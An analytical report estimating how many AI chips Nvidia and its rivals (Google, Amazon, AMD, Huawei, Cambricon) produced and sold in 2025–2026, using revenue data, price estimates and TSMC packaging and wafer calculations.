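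The best-documented Blackwell prices are for whole racks, and part of a rack's price counts as networking revenue. SemiAnalysis puts an NVL72 rack of 72 GB200s at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per chip. Networking was 18% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter Epoch AI looked at, and deducting that share leaves $36,000 to $40,000 per chip. HSBC's rack price was lower, at $2.6 million, or $36,000 per chip before any deduction. Huang's figure for a standalone Blackwell was $30,000 to $40,000.

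Epoch AI also estimated the price of a B200 from its manufacturing cost. The chip costs about $6,400 to make, which implies a price of $25,000 to $32,000 at a gross margin of 75 to 80%. Epoch AI gives this estimate less weight because nobody outside Nvidia knows the margin on that chip.

There is less evidence about the GB300's price. HSBC puts the price of a rack 15% above that of a GB200 rack. Apple reportedly paid $3.7 million to $4 million a rack, though as a smaller buyer it may have paid more than the hyperscalers.

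### One quarter worked through

The quarter to 27 April 2025 is a good example because Nvidia disclosed enough to split almost all of its revenue. Nvidia reported compute revenue of $60.4 billion for the same quarter of 2026, up 77% from a year earlier, so the 2025 figure was about $34.1 billion. If 97% of that was hardware, chips and servers brought in $33.1 billion.

Blackwell's share of nearly 70% is about $23.2 billion. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the US government stopped their sale to China in April. That leaves $5.3 billion for the H100 and H200. The table divides each amount by the geometric mean of Epoch AI's price range.

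| Chip | Revenue | Price per chip | Chips sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | $23.2 billion | $37,200 | 620,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $5.3 billion | $25,600 | 210,000 |
| H20 | $4.6 billion | $11,400 | 400,000 |
| All | $33.1 billion | | 1.23 million |

The H20 accounted for 14% of the revenue and a third of the chips, and Blackwell for 70% of the revenue and half of the chips. The Blackwell count would be 550,000 at the top of the GB200 price range and 700,000 at the bottom.

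The first calendar quarter of 2025 contains 64 of this fiscal quarter's 91 days and the last 26 days of the fiscal quarter before. Nvidia sold about 300,000 Blackwells in that earlier fiscal quarter. The calendar quarter therefore gets 64/91 of 620,000 plus 26/91 of 300,000, or about 520,000 Blackwells.

### Does the model match what Nvidia disclosed?

Huang's October 2025 sales totals, which exclude China, provide a direct check on the model. The model estimates that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million Hoppers by then, about 8% more than the 4 million Huang announced, and 2.54 million Blackwells, about 15% fewer than his 3 million. These errors partly cancel, so the model's combined total of 6.84 million chips is only 2% below Huang's 7 million.

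The Hopper comparison is not a fully independent test, because Epoch AI raised its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to Huang's disclosure. Huang also said that the 4 million Hoppers had earned $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI estimates Hopper revenue at $126 billion, which would mean 5 million Hoppers at $25,000 each, or 4.2 million at about $30,000. L40 sales probably explain little of the $26 billion difference, since one analyst forecast only $2 billion to $3 billion of them in 2023. Huang may have rounded heavily.

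Epoch AI describes no such adjustment to its Blackwell prices, and its model's estimate for Blackwell is 15% low. Epoch AI suggests that it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper, that some customers may have bought cheaper standalone B200s or B100s, or that its Blackwell prices may be too high in general.

The first can account for about half the gap. Cutting the Hopper count by 300,000 to match Huang would free up roughly $9 billion of revenue, enough for another 220,000 Blackwells. Prices would have to explain the rest. The model's Blackwell revenue through October 2025 is about $100 billion, so three million packages would have sold for an average of $33,000 each. That is the bottom of the GB200 price range, even though more than a third of the Blackwells in the model are the more expensive GB300s, so large buyers probably paid less than the rack prices suggest.

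Epoch AI left the difference unresolved because it wanted a model that would keep working for later chips. Its Blackwell counts for 2025 are probably somewhat low.

### Was Blackwell 75% of Nvidia's output?

Testing Shiller's 75% figure requires a full year of sales broken down by chip, so the next table applies the same steps to fiscal 2026 (27 January 2025 to 25 January 2026). The data-centre totals come from Nvidia's table of quarterly revenue.

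| Quarter ending | Data-centre revenue | Compute revenue | Blackwells | H100s and H200s | H20s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $39.1 billion | $34.1 billion | 0.62 million | 0.21 million | 0.40 million |
| July 2025 | $41.1 billion | $33.9 billion | 0.68 million | 0.20 million | 0.06 million |
| October 2025 | $51.2 billion | $43.0 billion | 0.94 million | 0.12 million | About 0 |
| January 2026 | $62.3 billion | $51.2 billion | 1.16 million | 0.08 million | About 0 |
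| Fiscal 2026 | $193.7 billion | $162.2 billion | 3.4 million | 0.6 million | 0.46 million |

The later rows need more guesswork than the first. For July, Nvidia (2025) announced that Blackwell revenue had grown 17% from the previous quarter, and Epoch AI estimates that about half of that revenue came from Blackwell Ultra. For October, Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* gives the compute figure. Epoch AI's total of 2.54 million leaves about 940,000 Blackwells for that quarter. They were worth some $39 billion, which leaves about $3 billion for Hopper.

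The January row is the least certain. It rests on the assumptions that Hopper revenue fell to $2 billion and that Blackwell Ultra still made up two-thirds of Blackwell revenue, as in October. If Hopper revenue was $5 billion instead, Blackwell's share of the year's packages would be about two percentage points lower.

Blackwell's share of computing power also depends on how fast each chip is. An H100 has 44% of a B200's peak speed at 16-bit precision, and the H200 is about as fast as the H100. The H20 is much slower. Blackwell's share is highest if the H20 is counted as zero and lowest if it is counted as a full H100.

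| Blackwell's share of Nvidia's sales | Fiscal 2026 | Calendar 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Packages | 76% | 70% |
| Revenue | 87% | 83% |
| Computing power | 88–93% | 84–90% |

Each of Blackwell's shares is lower for the calendar year than for Nvidia's fiscal year, because the calendar year includes most of January 2025, when Hoppers still led sales, instead of most of January 2026, when Nvidia sold almost nothing but Blackwells. Since the H20, a Hopper chip, is so slow, Blackwell's true share of computing power should be near the top of each range.

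Shiller's 75% is therefore a good estimate of Blackwell's share of packages, but it is too low for Blackwell's share of computing power, which the formula requires. Replacing 75% with 90% and keeping Shiller's other two inputs lowers the world total from 5.8 million to 4.9 million.

The revenue model also gives a better estimate of Blackwell sales in calendar 2025. It puts them at 3.2 million packages, or 3.7 million if the model is too low all year by the same proportion as in October. Shiller's 3.5 million falls within that range. Adding Hopper brings Nvidia's 2025 sales to between 3.5 million and 4.1 million Blackwell-equivalents. If Nvidia accounts for 80% of the world total, that total would be 4.4 million to 5.1 million.

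### Why the method is harder to use for fiscal 2027

Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $75.2 billion in the quarter ending in April 2026 to $89.0 billion in the July quarter and $107.6 billion in the October quarter. The three quarters total $272 billion, 40% more than all of fiscal 2026. Estimating chip output from revenue has become harder, partly because Nvidia changed how it reports.

Since the April 2026 quarter, Nvidia has reported two segments, Data Center and Edge Computing, instead of five (Our World in Data, 2026). Edge Computing combines gaming, cars and the other smaller categories, so data-centre revenue remains comparable with earlier years. However, Data Center is now divided by type of customer rather than into compute and networking. For the April quarter, Nvidia also gave the old split, with $60.4 billion for compute and $14.8 billion for networking. Its July results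 announcement (Nvidia, 2026) gives only the data-centre total, so a forecaster has to look for the split in the company's longer filings or estimate it.

Estimating compute revenue is risky because networking is growing faster than compute. Networking made up 13% of data-centre revenue in the April 2025 quarter, 16% in the October 2025 quarter and 20% in the April 2026 quarter. If its share was still 20% in the October 2026 quarter, compute revenue was $86 billion. If its share had risen to 25%, compute revenue was $81 billion, which would mean 6% fewer chips.

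Compute revenue may also include more products that are not GPUs. In August Nvidia said that the Groq 3 LPX, a separate kind of chip for running AI models, was in full production. It also announced that the AI company SpaceXAI would use its Vera processors, which Nvidia had until recently presented mainly as a companion to Rubin. A model that subtracts only software and cloud services would count this revenue as GPU sales.

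Prices are the bigger problem. Rubin brought in the $20 billion that Nvidia had forecast for the October quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*), but the company disclosed neither the number of Rubin systems it had shipped nor their average price (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). Huang's $500 billion forecast implies a price of $50,000 a package, including networking. At that price, $20 billion would be 400,000 packages. At $70,000, it would be fewer than 300,000.

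Nvidia's prices seem to be rising. Shilov reports that rising costs have led the company to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028. Its gross margin has stayed at about 75% even though memory has become more expensive, which suggests it is already passing higher costs on to customers. To keep that margin, it has to raise the price by $4,000 for every extra $1,000 of memory cost.

For the whole October 2026 quarter, compute revenue of $81 billion to $86 billion would mean 1.8 million to 1.9 million packages if the average price were still that of a GB300, about $43,000. If Rubin and more expensive memory have pushed the average to $55,000, the count would be 1.4 million or 1.5 million. The same method gives about 1.1 million packages for the October 2025 quarter, so Nvidia's chip output may have grown by much less over the year than its data-centre revenue, which grew by 110%.

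### Chips made but not sold

The model counts sales, so it leaves out the stock Nvidia has been building up. Nvidia's inventory grew from $11 billion to $15 billion during the July 2025 quarter, which executives quoted by S&P Global attributed to the Blackwell launch. It was $21.4 billion by January 2026 and $31.6 billion by July 2026, according to the company's balance sheet.

Inventory is valued at manufacturing cost, which is perhaps $8,000 for a Blackwell Ultra, going by Epoch AI's estimate of $6,400 for a B200 and about $1,500 for the additional memory. If the whole $10 billion increase in inventory in the first half of fiscal 2027 were finished Blackwell Ultras, it would represent nearly 1.3 million chips. The real number must be far smaller, because inventory is not all finished chips and Nvidia was also stocking up for Rubin. Still, the upper limit is large enough that sales could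 noticeably understate production in both years.

Write-downs make the correction harder because they reduce the value of inventory on the balance sheet while the chips stay in the warehouse. A forecaster who adds the change in inventory to sales will miss those chips. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for the H20s it could no longer sell to China. In the July 2025 quarter, it reversed $180 million of that charge and made about $650 million of H20 sales that the restrictions did not cover. At $11,400 per chip, those sales amount to about 57,000 chips, which the model records in the quarter Nvidia sold them even though TSMC had made them earlier.

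### Does the accounting inquiry matter?

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is investigating Nvidia's accounting. The inquiry is at an early stage and could end without charges, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*. Nobody has reported which practices the SEC is examining, according to Tangermann (2026) in *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for “Accounting Issues”*. There is no reason yet to change the revenue figures.

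The effect on chip counts would depend on what the SEC found. If Nvidia had recorded sales too early, some chips would belong in a later quarter, but the total over several years would barely change. If it had recorded revenue for chips it never delivered, the total would be too high. Problems with how Nvidia helps its customers pay would matter least, because a chip bought on credit still exists. That help includes $29 billion of cloud agreements and up to $105 billion of credit support for an OpenAI campus in Ohio, according to Peddie's *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27*.

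Comparing Nvidia's 2025 revenue with Huang's shipment totals gives no sign that the revenue was inflated. The revenue implies fewer Blackwells than Huang said Nvidia had shipped, whereas fictitious sales would have made it imply more. But both numbers come from Nvidia, so an independent check has to start with its suppliers.

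## What share of the world's AI chips does Nvidia make?

Nvidia made about 47% of the AI chips sold in the first nine months of 2025. Its chips accounted for about 65% of the computing power sold in that period and 79% of spending on AI chips. Shiller used 80% as Nvidia's share of computing power, which is too high, although it is a good estimate of Nvidia's share of spending.

### Three shares of the same sales

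All three percentages come from the quarterly sales data that Epoch AI generated in January 2026, which give the number, cost and computing power of each chip model sold. The data are complete only up to September 2025. Computing power is measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 with 8-bit numbers. Cost is the price the final buyer paid for the chip, which for a TPU is what Google paid Broadcom.

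The table uses the original figures except in the Amazon row. Epoch AI later cut its estimate for Trainium2, Amazon's main AI chip in 2025, by almost half, so that row uses the newer number.

| Designer | Chips | Spending | Computing power (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 3.28 million (47%) | $104.3 billion (79%) | 5.97 million (65%) |
| Google | 2.07 million (29%) | $8.9 billion (7%) | 1.86 million (20%) |
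| Amazon | 0.76 million (11%) | $3.0 billion (2%) | 0.51 million (6%) |
| Huawei | 0.60 million (9%) | $11.3 billion (9%) | 0.40 million (4%) |
| AMD | 0.31 million (4%) | $4.7 billion (4%) | 0.47 million (5%) |
| Total | 7.0 million | $132 billion | 9.2 million |

Epoch AI put Nvidia's share of computing power at "over 60%". That figure covers the total stock of chips rather than one year's sales, and it uses the old Trainium2 estimate. With that estimate, Nvidia's share of the nine months' sales would be 62%.

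In the same data, Nvidia's share of the computing power sold was also about 65% in 2024. That share is much steadier than in Morgan Stanley's wafer figures, where it rises from 51% to 77% between the two years.

### Why Nvidia's share of spending is so high

Nvidia charges far more than Google or Amazon pays for the same amount of computing power. The next table shows price divided by speed for each of the main chips of 2025.

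| Chip | Price | Speed in H100-equivalents | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v6e | $4,100 | 0.93 | $4,400 |
| Google TPU v7 | $12,000 | 2.33 | $5,100 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.67 | $5,900 |
| AMD MI300X | $12,500 | 1.32 | $9,500 |
| Nvidia B200 | $37,000 | 2.53 | $14,600 |
| Nvidia B300 | $43,000 | 2.53 | $17,000 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | $25,000 | 1.00 | $25,000 |
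| Huawei Ascend 910C | $20,000 | 0.77 | $26,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | $12,000 | 0.15 | $80,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that TPUs cost Google between about $2,000 and $15,000 each across the generations it models, while a Blackwell sells for over $30,000. The TPU v7 and the B200 are the clearest comparison because they are nearly the same speed. They also cost similar amounts to make, roughly $5,000 for the TPU and $6,400 for the B200, but Google pays about a third as much for its chip as Nvidia's customers pay for theirs.

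Most of that difference is profit. Epoch AI puts Broadcom's gross margin on TPUs at about 60%, so Google pays 2.5 times the manufacturing cost, while Nvidia's customers pay four times the cost because its margin is 75%. Epoch AI's superchip prices for Blackwell can also include other server parts, whereas its TPU prices cover only the chip module. TPU prices also exclude Google's own design work, so the true cost gap is somewhat smaller than the table shows.

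Huawei's chips and the H20 are expensive for their speed, probably because export controls left Chinese buyers with few alternatives. Huawei's share of spending is therefore about twice its share of computing power.

Counting chips has the opposite bias and understates Nvidia's share. The average Nvidia chip in the data is as fast as 1.8 H100s, even though nearly one in six is a slow H20. The average TPU is as fast as 0.9 H100s. Google therefore sold almost two-thirds as many chips as Nvidia but less than a third as much computing power.

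### Which measure fits 80%?

Nvidia's share comes close to 80% only when measured by spending. If Nvidia had 80% of the computing power, all its rivals together would have sold 1.5 million H100-equivalents in the nine months, but Google alone sold about 1.9 million. Even if Epoch AI's Blackwell count is as far below the true number as Huang's October 2025 announcement suggests, Nvidia's share of computing power rises only to 68%.

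虎嗅网's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site about Nvidia's competitors, gives Nvidia an even higher share, about 90% of the market for AI accelerators. That figure makes sense if it covers only chips that companies sell to one another and excludes those that Google and Amazon order for themselves. Removing Google's and Amazon's chips from the first table raises Nvidia's share of spending to 87%. A forecaster who used 90% to estimate world production from Nvidia's output would miss almost all of Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainiums.

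Lowering Nvidia's share from Shiller's 80% to 65% raises the estimated world total. But Shiller also put Blackwell's share of Nvidia's computing power at 75% when it was close to 90%, and correcting that lowers the total. The corrected shares multiply to 0.585 (0.90 × 0.65), against Shiller's 0.60 (0.75 × 0.80). Dividing 3.5 million Blackwells by 0.585 gives a world total of 6.0 million Blackwell-equivalents, close to the 5.8 million from Shiller's inputs.

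Nvidia's 2025 sales, estimated from its revenue at 3.5 million to 4.1 million Blackwell-equivalents, can also be used to estimate the world total. Dividing the low figure by a 65% Nvidia share and the high one by 68% gives 5.4 million to 6.0 million. The share is larger in the high estimate because Nvidia would have sold more Blackwells while its rivals' output stayed the same.

### Google: Broadcom's revenue and a cost model

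Google is by far Nvidia's largest rival, so it matters most for Nvidia's share. Epoch AI estimates the number of TPUs by dividing Google's estimated spending on them by their price.

Broadcom had almost exactly $20 billion of AI semiconductor revenue in its 2025 fiscal year. About 65% of that, or $13 billion, came from custom AI chips, and the rest came from networking. Google was the largest of several customers. For 2024, Epoch AI could subtract the $987 million that Meta paid Broadcom, which Meta had to disclose because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board. That left $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.

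There was no equally good figure for 2025, so Epoch AI estimated Google's TPU spending in two ways. It got $12 billion to $13 billion by assuming that this spending had grown as fast as Google's total capital spending, by about 75%. It got about $12 billion by using an estimate that Google accounted for 90% of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue. Other analysts' estimates range from $11 billion to $13 billion, so the spending is fairly well established.

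The price of a TPU is less certain. Epoch AI estimates it by adding up the cost of the logic die, memory, packaging and other parts, then applying Broadcom's margin, which it considers plausible anywhere from 50% to 65%. At 50%, TPUs would be 20% cheaper, and Google's spending would have bought 25% more of them. Nvidia's share of computing power would then be 62%.

Epoch AI also has to guess which TPUs Broadcom was making in each quarter, and relies heavily on conversations with experts to do so. It understands that each new TPU quickly replaces the old one in production, with much less overlap than between Nvidia's generations. In 2025 most TPUs were v6e models, and outside estimates agree on their price. Estimates for the v7 differ, with one research firm putting its price at $8,000 and others at $12,000 or $13,000. This disagreement hardly affects the 2025 count, because large-scale production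 of the v7 was not due until 2026. In a year when Google buys mostly v7s, a price of $8,000 rather than $12,000 would mean 50% more chips for the same money.

Epoch AI estimates that Google owned more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, and attributes this to Google's TPUs. This is further evidence that Google's share is large.

### Amazon: the Trainium2 correction

Epoch AI released its first database of AI chip sales on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. It estimated that Amazon had received 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. In a note in the data, Epoch AI wrote that it was "relatively confident" the total was above two million. Four weeks later Amazon announced a figure of 1.4 million.

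The original estimate started from two campuses in Project Rainier, a group of data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimated about 714,000 Trainium2 chips at New Carlisle, Indiana, and about 320,000 at Madison, Mississippi, or roughly one million in total. Amazon had confirmed that nearly 500,000 were in place at New Carlisle by October.

Epoch AI estimated the total number of Trainium2s from the one million at the two sites. Using SemiAnalysis's earlier report of Anthropic's Trainium capacity before the sites grew, it inferred that the two sites held 70 to 85% of Anthropic's chips. It then guessed that Anthropic used 60 to 90% of all Trainium2s. Dividing one million by the middle of both ranges gives 1.8 million. Epoch AI's fuller model, based on the same evidence, has a median of 1.9 million and a 90% range of 1.3 million to 2.7 million. The published figure of 2.5 million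 was near the top of that range.

Amazon said in its quarterly results on 5 February 2026 that Trainium2 was "fully subscribed with 1.4 million chips landed". It did not define "landed". If the word meant chips already running, the number delivered would be higher, because some would not yet have been installed. But the announcement came five weeks after the end of the year, so some of the chips may have arrived in January, which would make the year-end total lower. Epoch AI adopted 1.4 million as its best estimate for the end of 2025, with an error of perhaps 10%.

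If the site counts are right, the two campuses held about 74% of all Trainium2 chips, not the 41% implied by the 2.5 million estimate. The mistake was therefore probably in the shares rather than the chip count. Shiller's formula has the same weakness, since it also divides a number with some direct evidence behind it by shares with much less.

Amazon's total of 1.4 million Trainium2s also supports a forecast that Epoch AI had but did not rely on. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley expected TSMC to make 1.1 million Trainium2s that year. Epoch AI now attributes about 300,000 of Amazon's total to 2024, which leaves about 1.1 million for 2025.

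The correction removed 1.1 million chips, or about 0.7 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* had reported a world stock of more than 15 million H100-equivalents, so the error was about 5% of that stock. The error was proportionally much larger for Amazon, whose Trainium2 count had been 1.8 times too high.

Epoch AI still has less confidence in the figures for Amazon than in those for any other chip designer. It has no estimate for Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025. Morgan Stanley had forecast 180,000 Trainium3 chips for 2025, but the forecast was a year old by the time Epoch AI considered it. Estimates of how many older Trainium and Inferentia chips Amazon received in 2024 also range from 200,000 to one million, though these chips are slow enough that the difference has little effect on estimated computing power.

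### AMD, Huawei and Cambricon

The estimate for AMD is made much like the one for Nvidia, but with less detailed revenue data. AMD disclosed that its Instinct AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. For 2025, Epoch AI had to judge how much of AMD's data-centre revenue came from Instinct rather than server processors. It put Instinct's share at 25 to 40% in the second quarter, when export controls blocked a chip for China and demand for another model was weak, and at 40 to 53% in the third, when a new generation went on sale. Its ranges for Instinct revenue in the first three quarters add up to between $3.8 billion and $5.4 billion.

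AMD's prices are also uncertain. Microsoft reportedly pays about $10,000 for an MI300X, and others may pay up to $15,000. But AMD sells so few AI chips that these uncertainties matter little for the world total. Doubling its sales would lower Nvidia's share of computing power by only three percentage points.

For Huawei, Epoch AI combines estimates from other analysts, who disagree about the mix of chips as well as the total. SemiAnalysis expected 152,000 Ascend 910Bs and 653,000 newer 910Cs in 2025, while the brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. Bernstein's total is 13% lower, but its estimate implies 30% less computing power because a 910C is more than twice as fast as a 910B. Epoch AI leans towards SemiAnalysis's estimate, which is more detailed, and uses 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs.

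The market researcher IDC put Huawei's shipments in the first half of 2025 at a little over 300,000, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), a Chinese news report. Epoch AI's total for those six months is 400,000. Huawei may have sold fewer chips than Epoch AI assumes, or the two may be counting different products.

Cambricon is the best documented of the three and the least important for the world total. Its annual report lists 117,436 chips sold in 2025, including small chips for devices outside data centres. Epoch AI calculated from 2024 figures that the small chips sold for about 471 yuan each, or less than $70. At that price, Cambricon's 2025 revenue from them implies sales of about 7,200, which leaves about 110,000 Siyuan 590s, its main AI chip. Each has roughly a quarter of an H100's speed, so together they are equivalent to fewer than 30,000 H100s. Unlike most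 other designers, Cambricon publishes the number of chips it produced as well as the number it sold, and in 2025 it produced 127,673, about 10,000 more than it sold.

### The chips left out

Epoch AI leaves out several smaller AI chip programmes:

- Meta announced in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its MTIA chips. Epoch AI believes that most were early models with a small fraction of an H100's speed.
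- Microsoft has deployed some of its Maia chips but has published little about them.
- Intel hoped to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each about as fast as an H100 on paper. It then wrote off $361 million of Gaudi stock in the middle of that year, so it probably sold far fewer.
- Among the startups, Groq told investors to expect $500 million of revenue in 2025, before Nvidia in effect acquired it. Cerebras has a large contract with OpenAI, but there is little information about its shipments.

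The count excludes consumer GPUs too, but close to 90% of Nvidia's revenue comes from data centres.

Epoch AI thinks the omitted AI chip families probably account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. It gives three reasons. Its research on individual companies found no large producer among them, although it describes that research as fairly shallow. Estimates of who buys high-bandwidth memory and packaging suggest that little of either is left for another large producer. A company selling as many chips as AMD or Amazon would also attract more attention than any maker of the omitted chips has.

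The last reason is persuasive for American companies but weaker for Chinese ones. IDC's figures for the first half of 2026 give T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, 7% of China's market and Cambricon 5%, so Epoch AI tracks Cambricon but not the larger T-Head. Kunlunxin, part of the search company Baidu, and the chip designer Hygon have another 7% between them. Together, the shares of T-Head, Kunlunxin and Hygon imply about 280,000 chips in six months. If each chip is about as fast as a Siyuan 590, they add only about 70,000 H100-equivalents, far too few to exceed the 10% limit.

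If the omitted chips reached 10%, Nvidia's share of computing power in 2025 would fall from 65% to 58%, and the world total would rise to between 6.0 million and 6.7 million Blackwell-equivalents.

### How the share moved in 2026

The most recent figure, from Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (November 2026), is slightly lower, at about three-fifths of AI computing power. This may refer to all the chips in use instead of the year's sales, and it is too rounded to reliably show a change from 65%. The separate evidence on each rival is a better guide to whether Nvidia's share fell.

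Nvidia's biggest losses were in China. Its share of the data-centre AI chips sold there fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's reached 28%, according to IDC figures in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). 凤凰网 puts the totals at 678,000 chips for Nvidia, down 44% from a year earlier, and 572,000 for Huawei. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese designers together held more than half of their home market by July.

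These are shares of the number of chips, and IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it counted. Its figures imply that Nvidia sold 1.2 million AI chips in China in the first half of 2025, while Epoch AI counts about 515,000 H20s for the same period. IDC may include cheaper Nvidia cards that Epoch AI leaves out. If so, IDC's percentages are a poor measure of shares of computing power.

Huawei's gains in China also had little effect on Nvidia's share of the world's AI chips. Huawei's shipments grew by at most 90% over the year. Assuming an average price of $43,000 to $50,000, Nvidia's revenue suggests that it sold 2.5 million to 2.9 million packages worldwide in the first half of 2026. If nearly all were Blackwells, the computing power it sold grew by 75 to 100%, so Huawei probably grew no faster than Nvidia.

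AMD's data-centre revenue grew at a similar rate to Nvidia's. It more than doubled to $6.7 billion in the quarter before August 2026, according to 虎嗅网, though that figure includes server processors. Nvidia's more than doubled to $89.0 billion in its July quarter.

That leaves Google and Amazon as the rivals most likely to have reduced Nvidia's share. Between the first and third quarters of 2025, the computing power of the TPUs Google bought rose by 81%, while that of the chips Nvidia sold rose by 40%. Google's share of the world's new computing power rose from 17% to 21%, and Nvidia's fell from 66% to 64%. Large-scale production of the TPU v7 had not yet begun. According to 虎嗅网, Google and Amazon have also begun selling their chips to other companies, and Anthropic has signed contracts worth tens of billions of dollars for chips from Nvidia's competitors.

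Even so, Nvidia's share is slow to fall because its output is also growing. If that output doubled in 2026, its rivals' combined output would have to grow 2.5 times to bring Nvidia down from 65% to 60%. *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, June 2026) describes signs that Nvidia is also gaining in inference, the running of finished models. Google and Amazon have their own chips but still spend heavily on Nvidia's.

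A Nvidia share of about 60% is therefore plausible for 2026, but no full count of the year's TPUs and Trainiums supports it yet. If world production is estimated by dividing Nvidia's output by its share, using 60% instead of 65% would raise the estimate by 8%.

Nvidia's share of spending will become a worse guide to its share of chips made as Google sells more TPUs. Epoch AI previously used only the price Google paid Broadcom for TPUs, but it plans to use the average price that all TPU customers pay, including outside buyers such as Anthropic. If outside buyers pay more than Google, Nvidia's share of spending will fall even if each company makes the same number of chips.

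## What do wafer and packaging allocations say about output?

Estimates of packaging capacity suggest that TSMC and its partners packaged about six million AI chips for Nvidia in 2025, including four million Blackwells. Nvidia sold about 4.6 million chips that year, and the rest were in stock or on their way to customers. For 2026, Morgan Stanley's wafer figures imply 9.6 million chips, which is probably too high. TSMC has not confirmed any of the allocations behind these numbers.

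### How many packages fit on a wafer

The calculation has three inputs:

packages = CoWoS wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield

Packaging yield is the fraction of packages that still work after assembly. To estimate the number of packages per wafer, Epoch AI lays out a chip's logic dies and its HBM stacks, each 11 millimetres square, estimates the size of interposer they need, and calculates how many interposers fit on a 300-millimetre wafer.

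An H200 has one logic die of 814 mm² and six HBM stacks, which together cover about 1,540 mm². A Blackwell Ultra has two dies of about 850 mm² each and eight stacks, which together cover about 2,670 mm². A wafer has about 67,900 mm² of usable surface, excluding its outer 3 millimetres. Dividing the areas would give 44 H200s or 25 Blackwell Ultras per wafer. Morgan Stanley's analysts use much lower figures, 27 and 14 (Chan, Yen and colleagues, 2026, *AI Supply Chain*), because an interposer has to be larger than the parts it carries and rectangles leave gaps along the wafer's round edge. Larger rectangles leave larger gaps, so the number of packages falls slightly faster than their area grows.

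| Chip | HBM stacks | Packages per CoWoS wafer |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 6 | 27 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 4 | 17 |
| Google TPU v7 | 8 | 16 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 8 | 14 |
| AMD MI400 | 12 | 10 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 8 | 8 |

The number of Rubin packages per wafer is hard to explain. Chan and colleagues list the same die size and number of HBM stacks for Rubin as for the B300, but 43% fewer packages per wafer. Rubin may have other dies on the package or larger memory stacks, or the analysts may have allowed for early failures. If ten Rubins fit on a wafer, as with the MI400, rather than eight, the same wafers would produce 25% more Rubins.

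Packages are still getting bigger. In October 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the company was mass-producing packages five times the area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and developing versions nine and fourteen times that area, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. If those packages are square, a wafer would hold about twelve, five and three of them, respectively. TSMC is also developing a process that replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel, which would waste less space at the edges.

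Yield matters less than size. Hoppers, TPUs and AMD's chips use CoWoS-S, whose interposer is a single sheet of silicon, and Epoch AI puts its yield at 95 to 99%. Blackwell uses CoWoS-L, in which small pieces of silicon connect the dies. CoWoS-L yields were poor until Nvidia changed Blackwell's design in late 2024, and Epoch AI assumes they were still somewhat lower than CoWoS-S yields in 2025. By May 2026, CoWoS yields were above 98%, according to *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026).

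### Nvidia's packaging wafers in 2025

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used about 377,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, or 58.5% of the supply. At 14 packages per wafer and a 95% yield, that would be enough for 5.0 million Blackwells.

However, some of those wafers carried Hoppers. Roughly two million Hoppers probably went through packaging in 2025, including those Nvidia sold from about March onwards, most of the 700,000 H200s it held at the end of the year, and about half of the H20s it could not sell to China. The next table subtracts the wafers these Hoppers needed and assigns the rest to Blackwell.

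| Generation | CoWoS wafers | Packages per wafer | Yield | Packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 76,000 | 27 | 97% | 2.0 million |
| Blackwell | 301,000 | 14 | 95% | 4.0 million |
| Total | 377,000 | | | 6.0 million |

In the revenue model, Nvidia sold 3.2 million Blackwells and 1.4 million Hoppers in 2025. Another 0.8 million Blackwells were in stock, still in production or in transit at the end of the year.

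How wafers are split between Hopper and Blackwell affects the number of packages far more than their total computing power. Moving 10,000 wafers from Blackwell to Hopper adds about 130,000 packages, but an H200 is less than half as fast as a Blackwell, so total computing power falls slightly. Packaging wafers are therefore a better guide to computing power than to the number of chips.

### Logic wafers and memory

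The calculation for logic wafers needs two more inputs, the number of usable dies per wafer and the number of dies per package:

packages = logic wafers × usable dies per wafer ÷ dies per package × packaging yield

Packaging yield appears here too because a failed package takes working dies with it.

Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue from its 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre processes by the price of a wafer, then adds about a tenth for other manufacturers. That gives 3.8 million advanced logic wafers worldwide in 2025. Nvidia used 7.4% of them, or about 283,000. Each wafer has room for about 60 dies the size of Blackwell's. If 60% of those dies work, Nvidia had about 10.2 million usable dies, close to the 10.5 million needed for two million Hoppers and four million Blackwells.

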